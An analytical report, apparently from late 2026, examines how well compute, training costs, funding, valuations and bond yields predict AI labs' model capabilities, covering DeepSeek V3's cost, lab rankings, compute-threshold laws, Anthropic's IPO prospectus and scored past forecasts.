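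That share depends on an outside guess of how much compute GPT-4.5, the study's top model, was trained with. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4×10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the 1.2 to 3.5×10^26 that Epoch AI's hardware ranges imply. With the lower values and everything else unchanged, compute would explain 70 to 80% of the improvement in the top score between 2023 and 2025, instead of all of it. When they repeated the analysis without such guesses, compute was still the largest factor.

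Across all 809 models in the same data, however, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. Even within one company, and allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as models at the 10th. The two results are compatible because compute at the top grew about 5,000-fold over the period, enough to outweigh a 41-fold spread, but rival labs' budgets differ by far less than that.

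The spread gives a rough idea of how often the larger of two runs produces the better model, assuming that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the developers are otherwise equally good.

| Compute advantage | Chance that the larger run gives the better model |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

The true chances are probably somewhat higher for flagship models, because labs prepare them more carefully than the small and specialised models also in the data. But even a twofold advantage is weak evidence, and OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic at the end of 2025 was smaller than that.

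Compute is a better predictor of the highest score a good team could reach. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve through the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four of six tests, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of what they expected. On hard mathematics, the top scores at a given level of compute kept rising. Taking compute into account reduced the average error somewhat, from 3.6 points with a flat line to 2.2 with the curve.

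A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scores 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a relation in which the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by ten adds 15 points and doubling it adds 4.5.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a doubling of compute equals about four months of progress. The range of training run sizes for a lab with a $40 billion compute budget, 26 to 115 times GPT-4's, corresponds to a difference of about 10 points, or eight months of progress.

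### What changes capability besides the size of the run

Researchers agree that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year, but their estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got a 2.5-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is ninefold, and the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

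The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Tadepalli relied mainly on the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tracked the least training compute any model had used to match an older score, which shows how fast followers can catch up. Neither quite measures how fast the leading labs improve their own training.

The assumed rate of progress affects the capability estimate more than most of the financial inputs do. By the relation above, a year of progress adds 6 ECI points at a 2.5-fold rate and 15 at a tenfold rate. The range from 2-fold to 50-fold spans 21 points, twice the spread caused by uncertainty about the size of the run.

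The rate of efficiency improvement can't be determined from the index either. With unchanged methods, training compute would have to grow 8.6-fold a year to produce the index's rise of 14 points a year. Efficiency must therefore have improved 8.6-fold a year if the best models' training compute didn't grow, but only 1.7-fold if it grew fivefold a year, as it has for the largest runs. Labs seldom publish how much compute they used to train their best models, which is the figure needed to tell these cases apart.

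A cost figure becomes less informative as it ages, because training grows more efficient and the same money buys a better model each year. Comparisons of labs at one date are less affected, since many methods spread between labs. Some efficiency gains are also larger in bigger training runs, so labs that spend more benefit more from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a combined gain of about 8-fold from a series of innovations in very small runs. When it extrapolated to 2023 budgets, it found a 352-fold gain from just one of them, the switch from an older network design to the Transformer that language models now use.

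That extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the exact number is not very reliable. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests that also suggest the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

When labs began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, small amounts of spending greatly improved capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with the same post-training budget could perform equally well after only $20 million of pre-training. Spending was a poor guide to capability during that change, because a lab that adopted the methods early could beat one that spent nine times as much.

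The advantage was temporary. Post-training had typically used about a hundredth of the compute of pre-training, and by one estimate labs could increase it tenfold every four months. At that pace it would match pre-training after eight months, and further increases would require a larger total budget. Money then becomes a useful guide to capability again, although a FLOP count remains less useful because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

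**Compute used while answering.** A model can also do better by working longer on each question. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the same underlying model, yet Epoch AI scores them at 158.7 and 161.7. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but using 1.6 times the training compute would add the same three points. The size of a training run is therefore a weaker guide to the best result a lab can obtain, and the lab's total compute is a better one, because a lab with many chips can use far more computation on its own hardest problems than a customer would pay for.

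Better data may explain more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test, although Epoch AI notes that the two took about the same training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Funding figures are more informative than chip counts here because they include spending on data.

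A lab can train its own model on many answers from a stronger one, such as a rival's, a method loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters kept most of R1's ability, scoring 94% on a mathematics test against R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science against 72%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% and 34%. Distillation can transfer narrow skills with little compute, but it transfers broad knowledge much less well.

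Distillation needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anson Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A lab that distils a rival's model therefore has a more capable model than its own spending suggests, because the rival paid for part of the work. The rival can stop this by keeping its best models private.

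### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a cost of $5.576 million for the final training run of its model V3, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3. Many people then took the $5.6 million as the cost of matching OpenAI, and AI share prices fell sharply.

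DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 is plausible for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Completing that in 2.788 million chip-hours requires 33% utilisation at the H100's 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. At rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

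DeepSeek stated that the sum excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost $61 million, not counting buildings or networking. The sum also left out R1's extra training, though DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000. If V3's run made up the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

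GPT-4o's training run took an estimated 1 to 5×10^25 FLOP, which would cost $19 million to $93 million at 30% utilisation and the same GPU rental price as DeepSeek-V3's run. That is 3 to 17 times as much as V3's run cost. The popular comparison gives a much larger ratio because it sets V3's single run against other companies' whole budgets. OpenAI's research compute, for example, cost about $5 billion in 2024, some 900 times as much as V3's run.

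V3 was still an efficient model. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored 133 on the ECI, 7 points higher, with less than a sixth of the compute. Together, the higher score and lower compute imply that efficiency improved about fivefold a year, which is well within the published estimates. The price surprised people who had not been following the trend, but DeepSeek was roughly on it.

The cost of a final training run is also close to what another lab would pay to repeat the result if it already knew exactly what to do. It excludes the experiments needed to work that out, some of which, for V3, took place at other labs. The $5.6 million figure is therefore useful for estimating how cheaply others could repeat the result, but it is too low by a factor of ten or more as an estimate of the budget a lab needs to get there first.

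### Labs compared in September 2026

The table shows each large American lab's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and its best ECI score on September 1, 2026. The eight-month gap roughly allows for the time between having chips and releasing a model.

| Lab | Compute, H100e | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
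| Anthropic | 1.19m | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |

The lab with more compute has the higher score in seven of the ten possible pairs. The rank correlation is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A random ordering of the five labs would agree at least that well about one time in six. Funding is no better than compute at predicting which lab scores highest. Anthropic led, although it had announced about $124 billion of new money since January 2023 and OpenAI had announced about $179 billion.

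The result changes with the date and the test. Two weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If the other labs' scores stayed the same, OpenAI's new lead raised the correlation to 0.8. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first on September 4, followed by OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, with Google behind two Chinese labs. That order gives a correlation of only 0.2. Timing probably explains part of Google's low rank, since its best-scoring model that day came from its smaller and cheaper Flash series.

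Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some models, which allows a more direct comparison between them. It marks the first three figures below as speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
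| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

Among competitive models released within a few months of one another, the size of the training run barely predicted the score. Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which should have given it a 31-point lead, but it scored only one point higher. Five months of general progress explain perhaps 6 points of the 30-point shortfall. Distillation, better data and poor optimisation of Grok 4 may explain some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

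### The lag of Chinese and open-weight models

Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese labs with much less money than their American rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's best model was 10 points ahead of Z.ai's and 15 points ahead of MiniMax's. A tenfold difference in compute predicts a 15-point gap, so these gaps are about as large as expected, or a little smaller.

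According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It put the average lag for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. Those two figures don't match well, because the frontier usually takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. The four-month figure is right for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level an American model had first passed in March.

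The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted Kimi K3's release with Dario Amodei's remark ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. His claim could still hold even if a model rivals the leaders on general tests, and in October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cyber. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens when a leading lab finds a new method and closes as others copy it, so the size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured.

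The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, despite 23 times as much private AI investment in the United States ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). Private investment is a poor proxy for training compute because it covers thousands of companies that train no large models and leaves out what Alibaba or Google spends from its own profits. Even so, large funding gaps have coincided with a lead that lasts months, and funding has been a better predictor of who is ahead than of how far ahead they are.

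### Laws that use compute, cost or revenue as a trigger

Lawmakers, like outside analysts, want to identify dangerous models before anyone has tested them, and compute and money are among the few things they can measure in advance.

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Supporters argued that this would cover the riskiest models while sparing start-ups and universities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that focusing on the most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security.

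The bill's compute and cost tests would also have diverged over time. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $185 million at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. If chips do 30% more computation per dollar each year, the cost drops below the bill's $100 million threshold in a little over two years, and the bill would then no longer have covered a run of that size.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, has no cost test. It keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face its heaviest duties, which include publishing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Revenue is easy to check and shows who can afford compliance, but it has little to do with danger. A lab with billions from investors but no products on sale would escape the heaviest duties.

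The compute threshold can miss models that are more capable than those it catches, as the table of models shows. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and that GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 took less, though both scored higher than Grok 4. (OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5.) *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that efficiency gains will keep weakening any fixed threshold, so governments would have to lower it repeatedly, and that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. If efficiency tripled each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in four years. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer testing, and that the most capable new models will usually come from developers with a lot of compute.

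In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies instead of individual models. The rules would apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, such as $1 billion. This would cover experiments, unreleased models and internal use, which a threshold based on a single training run can miss.

A regulatory trigger based on research spending would still miss a company that cheaply follows others' work, as it might have missed DeepSeek with V3. Regulators would also have to define research spending themselves, because companies don't separate it consistently in their accounts.

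## What valuations say about unreleased models

Private investors see documents that the public does not, so some people treat a rising valuation as indirect evidence of a strong unreleased model. This inference holds only if investors learn about the models themselves and pay more because of what they learn. The rise must also be larger than ordinary business news can explain.

### What investors learn before they buy

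US law lets a company sell shares privately to professional investors without giving them any fixed list of facts. Investors negotiate what they see, which usually includes accounts, forecasts and major contracts, and sometimes a product demonstration. The company may not deceive them, but it can refuse to discuss its research.

The investor documents leaked from AI labs mostly concern money and computing, as with OpenAI's 2024 compute budget and its memo on Anthropic's capacity. Leaks also reduce investors' information advantage over the public. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1*, compiled by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, cited a press figure of $4.8 billion for the company's first-quarter revenue. The prospectus implies $4.73 billion, so the press figure was less than 2% off.

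Suppliers that invest in a lab can learn more about its models, as Nvidia did when some of its employees used GPT-5.5 before its release. But suppliers also profit from the lab's orders, so their willingness to invest is weak evidence about its models. In November, Nvidia and six other suppliers bought Anthropic shares at $83, the same price the public paid, so the price is not evidence that they knew of a remarkable model.

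A public listing has stricter rules. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The press had the draft by late September, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026).

A US prospectus must describe the company's business, its main risks, its accounts and any known trends likely to have a material effect on its results. No rule specifically requires an AI company to list the models it is training, their size or their test scores, but the company must include any material fact needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. Anthropic would have broken this requirement if it had described its next model as a likely source of growth while knowing that the model had failed.

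Buyers can sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. Buyers can recover at most the offer price, which totals $93.5 billion for Anthropic's public offering. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

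These rules deter a company from hiding bad news much more than from hiding good news. Buyers can sue only if they lost money, and an undisclosed breakthrough would not normally cause a loss. A prospectus is therefore better evidence that a lab has no serious hidden problem than that it has no hidden strength. The rules also discourage forecasts, because the legal protection for listed companies' forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's filing contains no forecast.

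### Anthropic's warning about faster research

Anthropic came closest to disclosing something about unreleased models in a risk factor it added on November 2. Rijo reports that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for deciding which safety measures its models need.

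Anthropic's risk-factor statement about "future models" is stronger evidence than a valuation, because Anthropic made it under legal liability and it concerns models directly. But risk factors tend to be broad, since a company loses little by warning too much. The wording also combines estimates with expectations, so it doesn't necessarily refer to a finished model. A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, which may have been one of these models.

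Anthropic's open pitch to investors also included automating research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors who believed in the plan could have paid more for the shares without seeing any secret results.

### How much revenue growth explains

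A company's valuation is usually explained as the profit investors expect, adjusted for risk and delay. Anthropic's profits are too small and erratic to compare with its price, so revenue gives a steadier comparison. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) reports an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, by the company's own adjusted accounting. The listing valued the company at more than 460 times that profit, annualised.

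The table divides each valuation by the revenue run rate nearest in date. Anthropic announced the first two run rates with its funding rounds. The May figure comes from AllMind, the July figure from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the last from Ehsan.

| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | $5bn | 37 |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
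| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 20.5 |
| End of July 2026 | $965bn (May's price) | $65bn | 14.8 |
| November 2026 | about $1,500bn | $81bn | 18.5 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold from September 2025 to November 2026, while its revenue run rate rose about sixteenfold, so revenue growth can account for the whole increase in valuation. The ratio of valuation to run rate appears to rise after July because the July figure uses an older valuation, as Anthropic held no funding round that month.

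Because revenue is growing so fast, the multiple depends on the date of the revenue figure. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and using that figure for the February round gives a multiple of 42 instead of 27. Run rate is also a generous measure. Ehsan explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, so one strong month raises the result considerably. The November multiple is 22 when calculated from annualised third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion.

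The number of shares counted can matter even more. For the price range that Anthropic proposed on November 10, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a top valuation of $1.02 trillion, while Euronews' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO* (2026) gave $1.4 trillion. The multiples are 12.6 and 17.3. Someone who compared the May valuation, which includes shares not yet issued, with the lower November figure would wrongly conclude that confidence had collapsed.

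A lab's valuation multiple can fall even if it has a strong unreleased model. Multiples normally fall as growth slows, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 144% to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Investors who privately knew of a strong model might have kept the multiple from falling further, but to detect that, an outsider would need to know what they would have paid otherwise.

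Anthropic's revenue growth could justify the $380 billion valuation in its February round without a secret model. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the company's revenue had been growing about sevenfold a year since July 2025. If that growth continued, its run rate would rise from $9 billion to $63 billion by the end of 2026, making the valuation six times the expected run rate. Epoch AI called such extrapolation aggressive, but even with fourfold growth the valuation would have been under 11 times the expected run rate. Anthropic's run rate passed $63 billion by the end of July.

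Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of whether unreleased models raise valuations. Investors in the May round already knew about this restricted model and its unusual hacking ability, yet the valuation's multiple of revenue fell from 27 in February to 20.5 in May. Mythos may have raised the valuation, but its effect was too small to stand out against the growth in revenue.

Mowshowitz noted that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue became known. Political news affects AI shares too. On November 5, the Nasdaq index had its largest one-day fall in 19 months, which The Straits Times attributed to fears of regulation after the US midterm elections.

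Factors unrelated to models can also affect a valuation. In its June 2026 scorecard for Anthropic, PitchBook treated governance and the supply of chips after 2029 as factors in the listing price. Scarcity may also raise prices, because few AI labs have publicly traded shares. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), though he has an interest in that being true.

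These influences can hide the effect of a good model. If a new model raised Anthropic's expected profits by 10%, the company's $1.5 trillion valuation would rise by $150 billion. By comparison, the shares' fall from their first-day high to that day's close cut the company's value by roughly $325 billion, based on the same share count. CBS News quoted one explanation for the volatility, "wildly different opinions" about how profitable Anthropic would become.

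### One valuation from very different models

Suppose investors value a lab at $1.5 trillion and want a return of 10% a year for five years. The lab must then be worth about $2.4 trillion. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, the lab needs an annual profit of about $97 billion. The table shows three ways to reach that profit from a run rate of $81 billion, ignoring new shares and dividends.

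| Models and market | Profit margin | Revenue needed | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models, fierce price competition | 10% | $966bn | 64% |
| Good models, moderate competition | 20% | $483bn | 43% |
| Ordinary models, loyal customers | 40% | $242bn | 24% |

Two investors could agree on the price of a share while expecting very different models. In the top row, the models do work worth nearly a trillion dollars a year, but rivals have similar models, so most of the benefit goes to customers and chip suppliers. In the bottom row, the lab sells a quarter as much but keeps four times as much of each dollar.

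Anthropic's recent accounts show how quickly margins can change. Its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 1,056% of revenue in 2023 to 160% in 2025, according to *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a report on the prospectus by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Huxiu gives 48% for the first half of 2026, but the company's bills show that this figure covers only the second quarter and that the half-year figure was 55%. The share rose to 58% in the third quarter, when Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity. An investor might reasonably have changed a profit forecast after any of these figures without learning anything about a new model.

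Valuations depend on unreleased models because investors are paying for a long series of future models, most of which nobody has started to train. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If that continues, almost none of its revenue in 2031 will come from a model that exists today. A finished but secret model would matter to investors mainly as evidence that the company can keep producing good ones.

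### Labs worth billions before their first model

Some labs have had no revenue or released models for investors to value. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In September 2024, when it had about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025, its reported valuation was $32 billion.

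The September valuation cannot have reflected a finished large model. The company was three months old, about the length of the shortest typical pre-training run, and it was raising the money partly to buy compute. By the following April it could have run substantial experiments, and investors may have seen promising results, though it is impossible to tell from the valuation alone.

A small chance of enormous success is enough to explain such a price. If success means matching Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its listing, a 2.1% chance of success is worth about $32 billion, before allowing for delay and dilution from new shares. Investors were also buying a team that larger companies wanted. Meta reportedly tried to acquire Safe Superintelligence in 2025, then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. An interested buyer limits investors' possible losses, at least while the researchers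 stay.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had no product when it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025. In October 2025, it released Tinker, a service that customers use to adapt open-weight models made by other developers. Tinker is not evidence that the lab had a powerful model of its own when it raised the money. Safe Superintelligence had released no model by the end of 2025.

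The two labs make it harder to infer hidden models from valuations, because investors paid billions for stakes in them when they had little or nothing to hide. The labs' reputations and plans were public, and the investors' main advantage over other people was being allowed to buy shares.

### Interest rates and the arrival of transformative AI

Economists have also looked for expectations about AI in bond markets, where prices reflect the views of many more investors. In a 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. They developed the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

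People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer higher rates in either case. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

A calculation shows how confident markets would have to be for the effect on interest rates to stand out. If a 30-year bond's payout would be almost worthless to its owner after either outcome, and the probability of one of them within 30 years is *p*, the bond's price falls by the fraction *p* and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30. A 10% probability adds only 0.35 percentage points, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. A 50% probability adds 2.3 points, and a 90% probability adds 7.7. Low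 rates are therefore good evidence that markets did not confidently expect transformative AI, but weak evidence that they dismissed it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, if AI produces medical treatments that no one can buy today, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down. Other critics doubt that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend freely, since they would still owe the money if the world survived.

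*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives a reason for rates to rise even further. In its model, a household's share of the income from AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to save beforehand. They accept low returns from productive capital but demand high interest to lend their wealth to others. One-year rates reach 10 to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If the model is right, low rates are even harder to reconcile with a market that expects transformative AI soon.

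Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on both government and corporate bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. One would expect yields to rise instead if each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer.

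*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the study to more open-weight models and compares the changes in yields with those around placebo dates. Long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, since anyone can use an open model without paying its developer. But both studies cover few releases, and over several weeks inflation figures or central bank decisions can move yields more than any model release does.

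Bond yields rose in 2026, but that is poor evidence that beliefs about AI changed. The Straits Times described rising yields alongside geopolitical turmoil, and technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Interest rates also reflect conditions across the whole economy, so they cannot be used to identify which lab has a strong model.

Anthropic's daily share price now allows a more direct test. If investors already know how good an unreleased model is, the shares should move little on its release. A large jump, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, would mean the earlier price had not fully reflected the model.

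## Past inferences from money to models, checked against what happened

Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to test how well their price predicts new models. But several researchers have published forecasts of AI labs' spending, compute and training run sizes since 2020, and some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

### Four forecasts of spending and scale

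In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI could transform the economy. She assumed that a company would pay $1 billion for one training run by 2025, and that this figure would double every two years after that. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1, and projected from that trend that the largest would pass $1 billion by 2027.

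In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that projected training clusters growing tenfold every two years, from about 10,000 H100 equivalents in 2022 to a million around 2026 and 100 million around 2030. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) works out the compute behind AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress led by a fictional company. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which the scenario's creators score their own work, includes the scenario's forecasts for that company's revenue and valuation.

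| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: largest run in 2025 | $1bn | $0.5–0.9bn | 1.1 to 2 times too high |
| Cottier and colleagues: largest run by July 2025, on trend | $0.31bn | about $0.5bn | 1.6 times too low |
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster, about 2026 | 1m H100e | about 1m | Very small |
| Aschenbrenner: one company's AI revenue run rate, mid-2026 | $100bn | $65bn | 1.5 times too high |
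| Dean: leading lab's average compute, 2025 | 1m H100e | 0.9m | 1.1 times too high |
| Dean: the same, 2026 | 4m H100e | about 2.9m | 1.4 times too high |
| Dean: leading lab's compute bill, 2026 | $30–40bn | $50bn planned | 1.3 to 1.7 times too low |
| Dean: largest run by February 2026 | 4×10^27 FLOP | about 5×10^26 | 8 times too high |
| AI 2027: leading company's run rate, 2026 | $55bn | $81bn | 1.5 times too low |
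| AI 2027: leading company's valuation, 2026 | $2.5tn | about $1.5tn | 1.7 times too high |

**Cotra.** The outcome in the first row is the cost of Grok 4, the largest run of 2025 with a public estimate, which Epoch AI puts at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, the same run would cost about $930 million. xAI probably saved part of the difference by owning its chips. Even the larger error is small for a forecast made when the biggest run had cost a few million dollars.

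Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. That means 32% more compute per dollar each year, almost exactly what Epoch AI has measured since. But she underestimated how fast algorithmic efficiency would improve. She expected the compute needed for a given capability to halve every two to three years, but it halves in nine months even at 2.5-fold improvement a year, the low end of recent central estimates. Over five years, the two rates differ by a factor of about 24.

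Cottier and colleagues forecast a billion-dollar training run, and the forecast is not yet due. They estimated that training GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting energy and the share of the hardware's life that the run used up. If that cost grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach $310 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and $1 billion in November 2026. At the top of their growth range, the 2025 figure would be $560 million, so Grok 4 was expensive but within what they thought possible.

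No lab has published the cost of a billion-dollar run, but OpenAI had enough money for one in 2026. If half of its planned $50 billion went to research, and final runs took the same share as in 2024, the largest run would cost about $1.9 billion. That is higher than both Cotra's assumption for 2026 ($1.4 billion) and Cottier's trend. However, this is an estimate of what OpenAI could afford if its spending followed past patterns, and it may have chosen a smaller run.

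**Aschenbrenner.** Aschenbrenner expected a cluster of about a million H100e to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about a gigawatt. OpenAI's site at Abilene reached an estimated 1.02 million H100e in November 2026, at a capital cost of about $31 billion, and its chips and their servers draw about 0.84 gigawatts. This is the best result in the table, although his forecasts used round numbers a factor of ten apart and would have been hard to miss by much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has ever used the whole site for a single training run.

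His revenue forecast did worse. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from early 2026, called it "his clearest miss", with $60 billion as the best figure at the time. A commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two did not seem bad with months still to go. Anthropic reached $65 billion at the end of July, a month after the forecast's date, and $81 billion by November. A later evaluation, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), found three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four unresolved or too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that open models would fall behind, has little to do with money.

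Dean's AI 2027 forecast covers every step from chip production to the training run. Its estimates for the early steps held up well. Dean expected a world total of 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading lab to use 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is "low double-digit" gigawatts.

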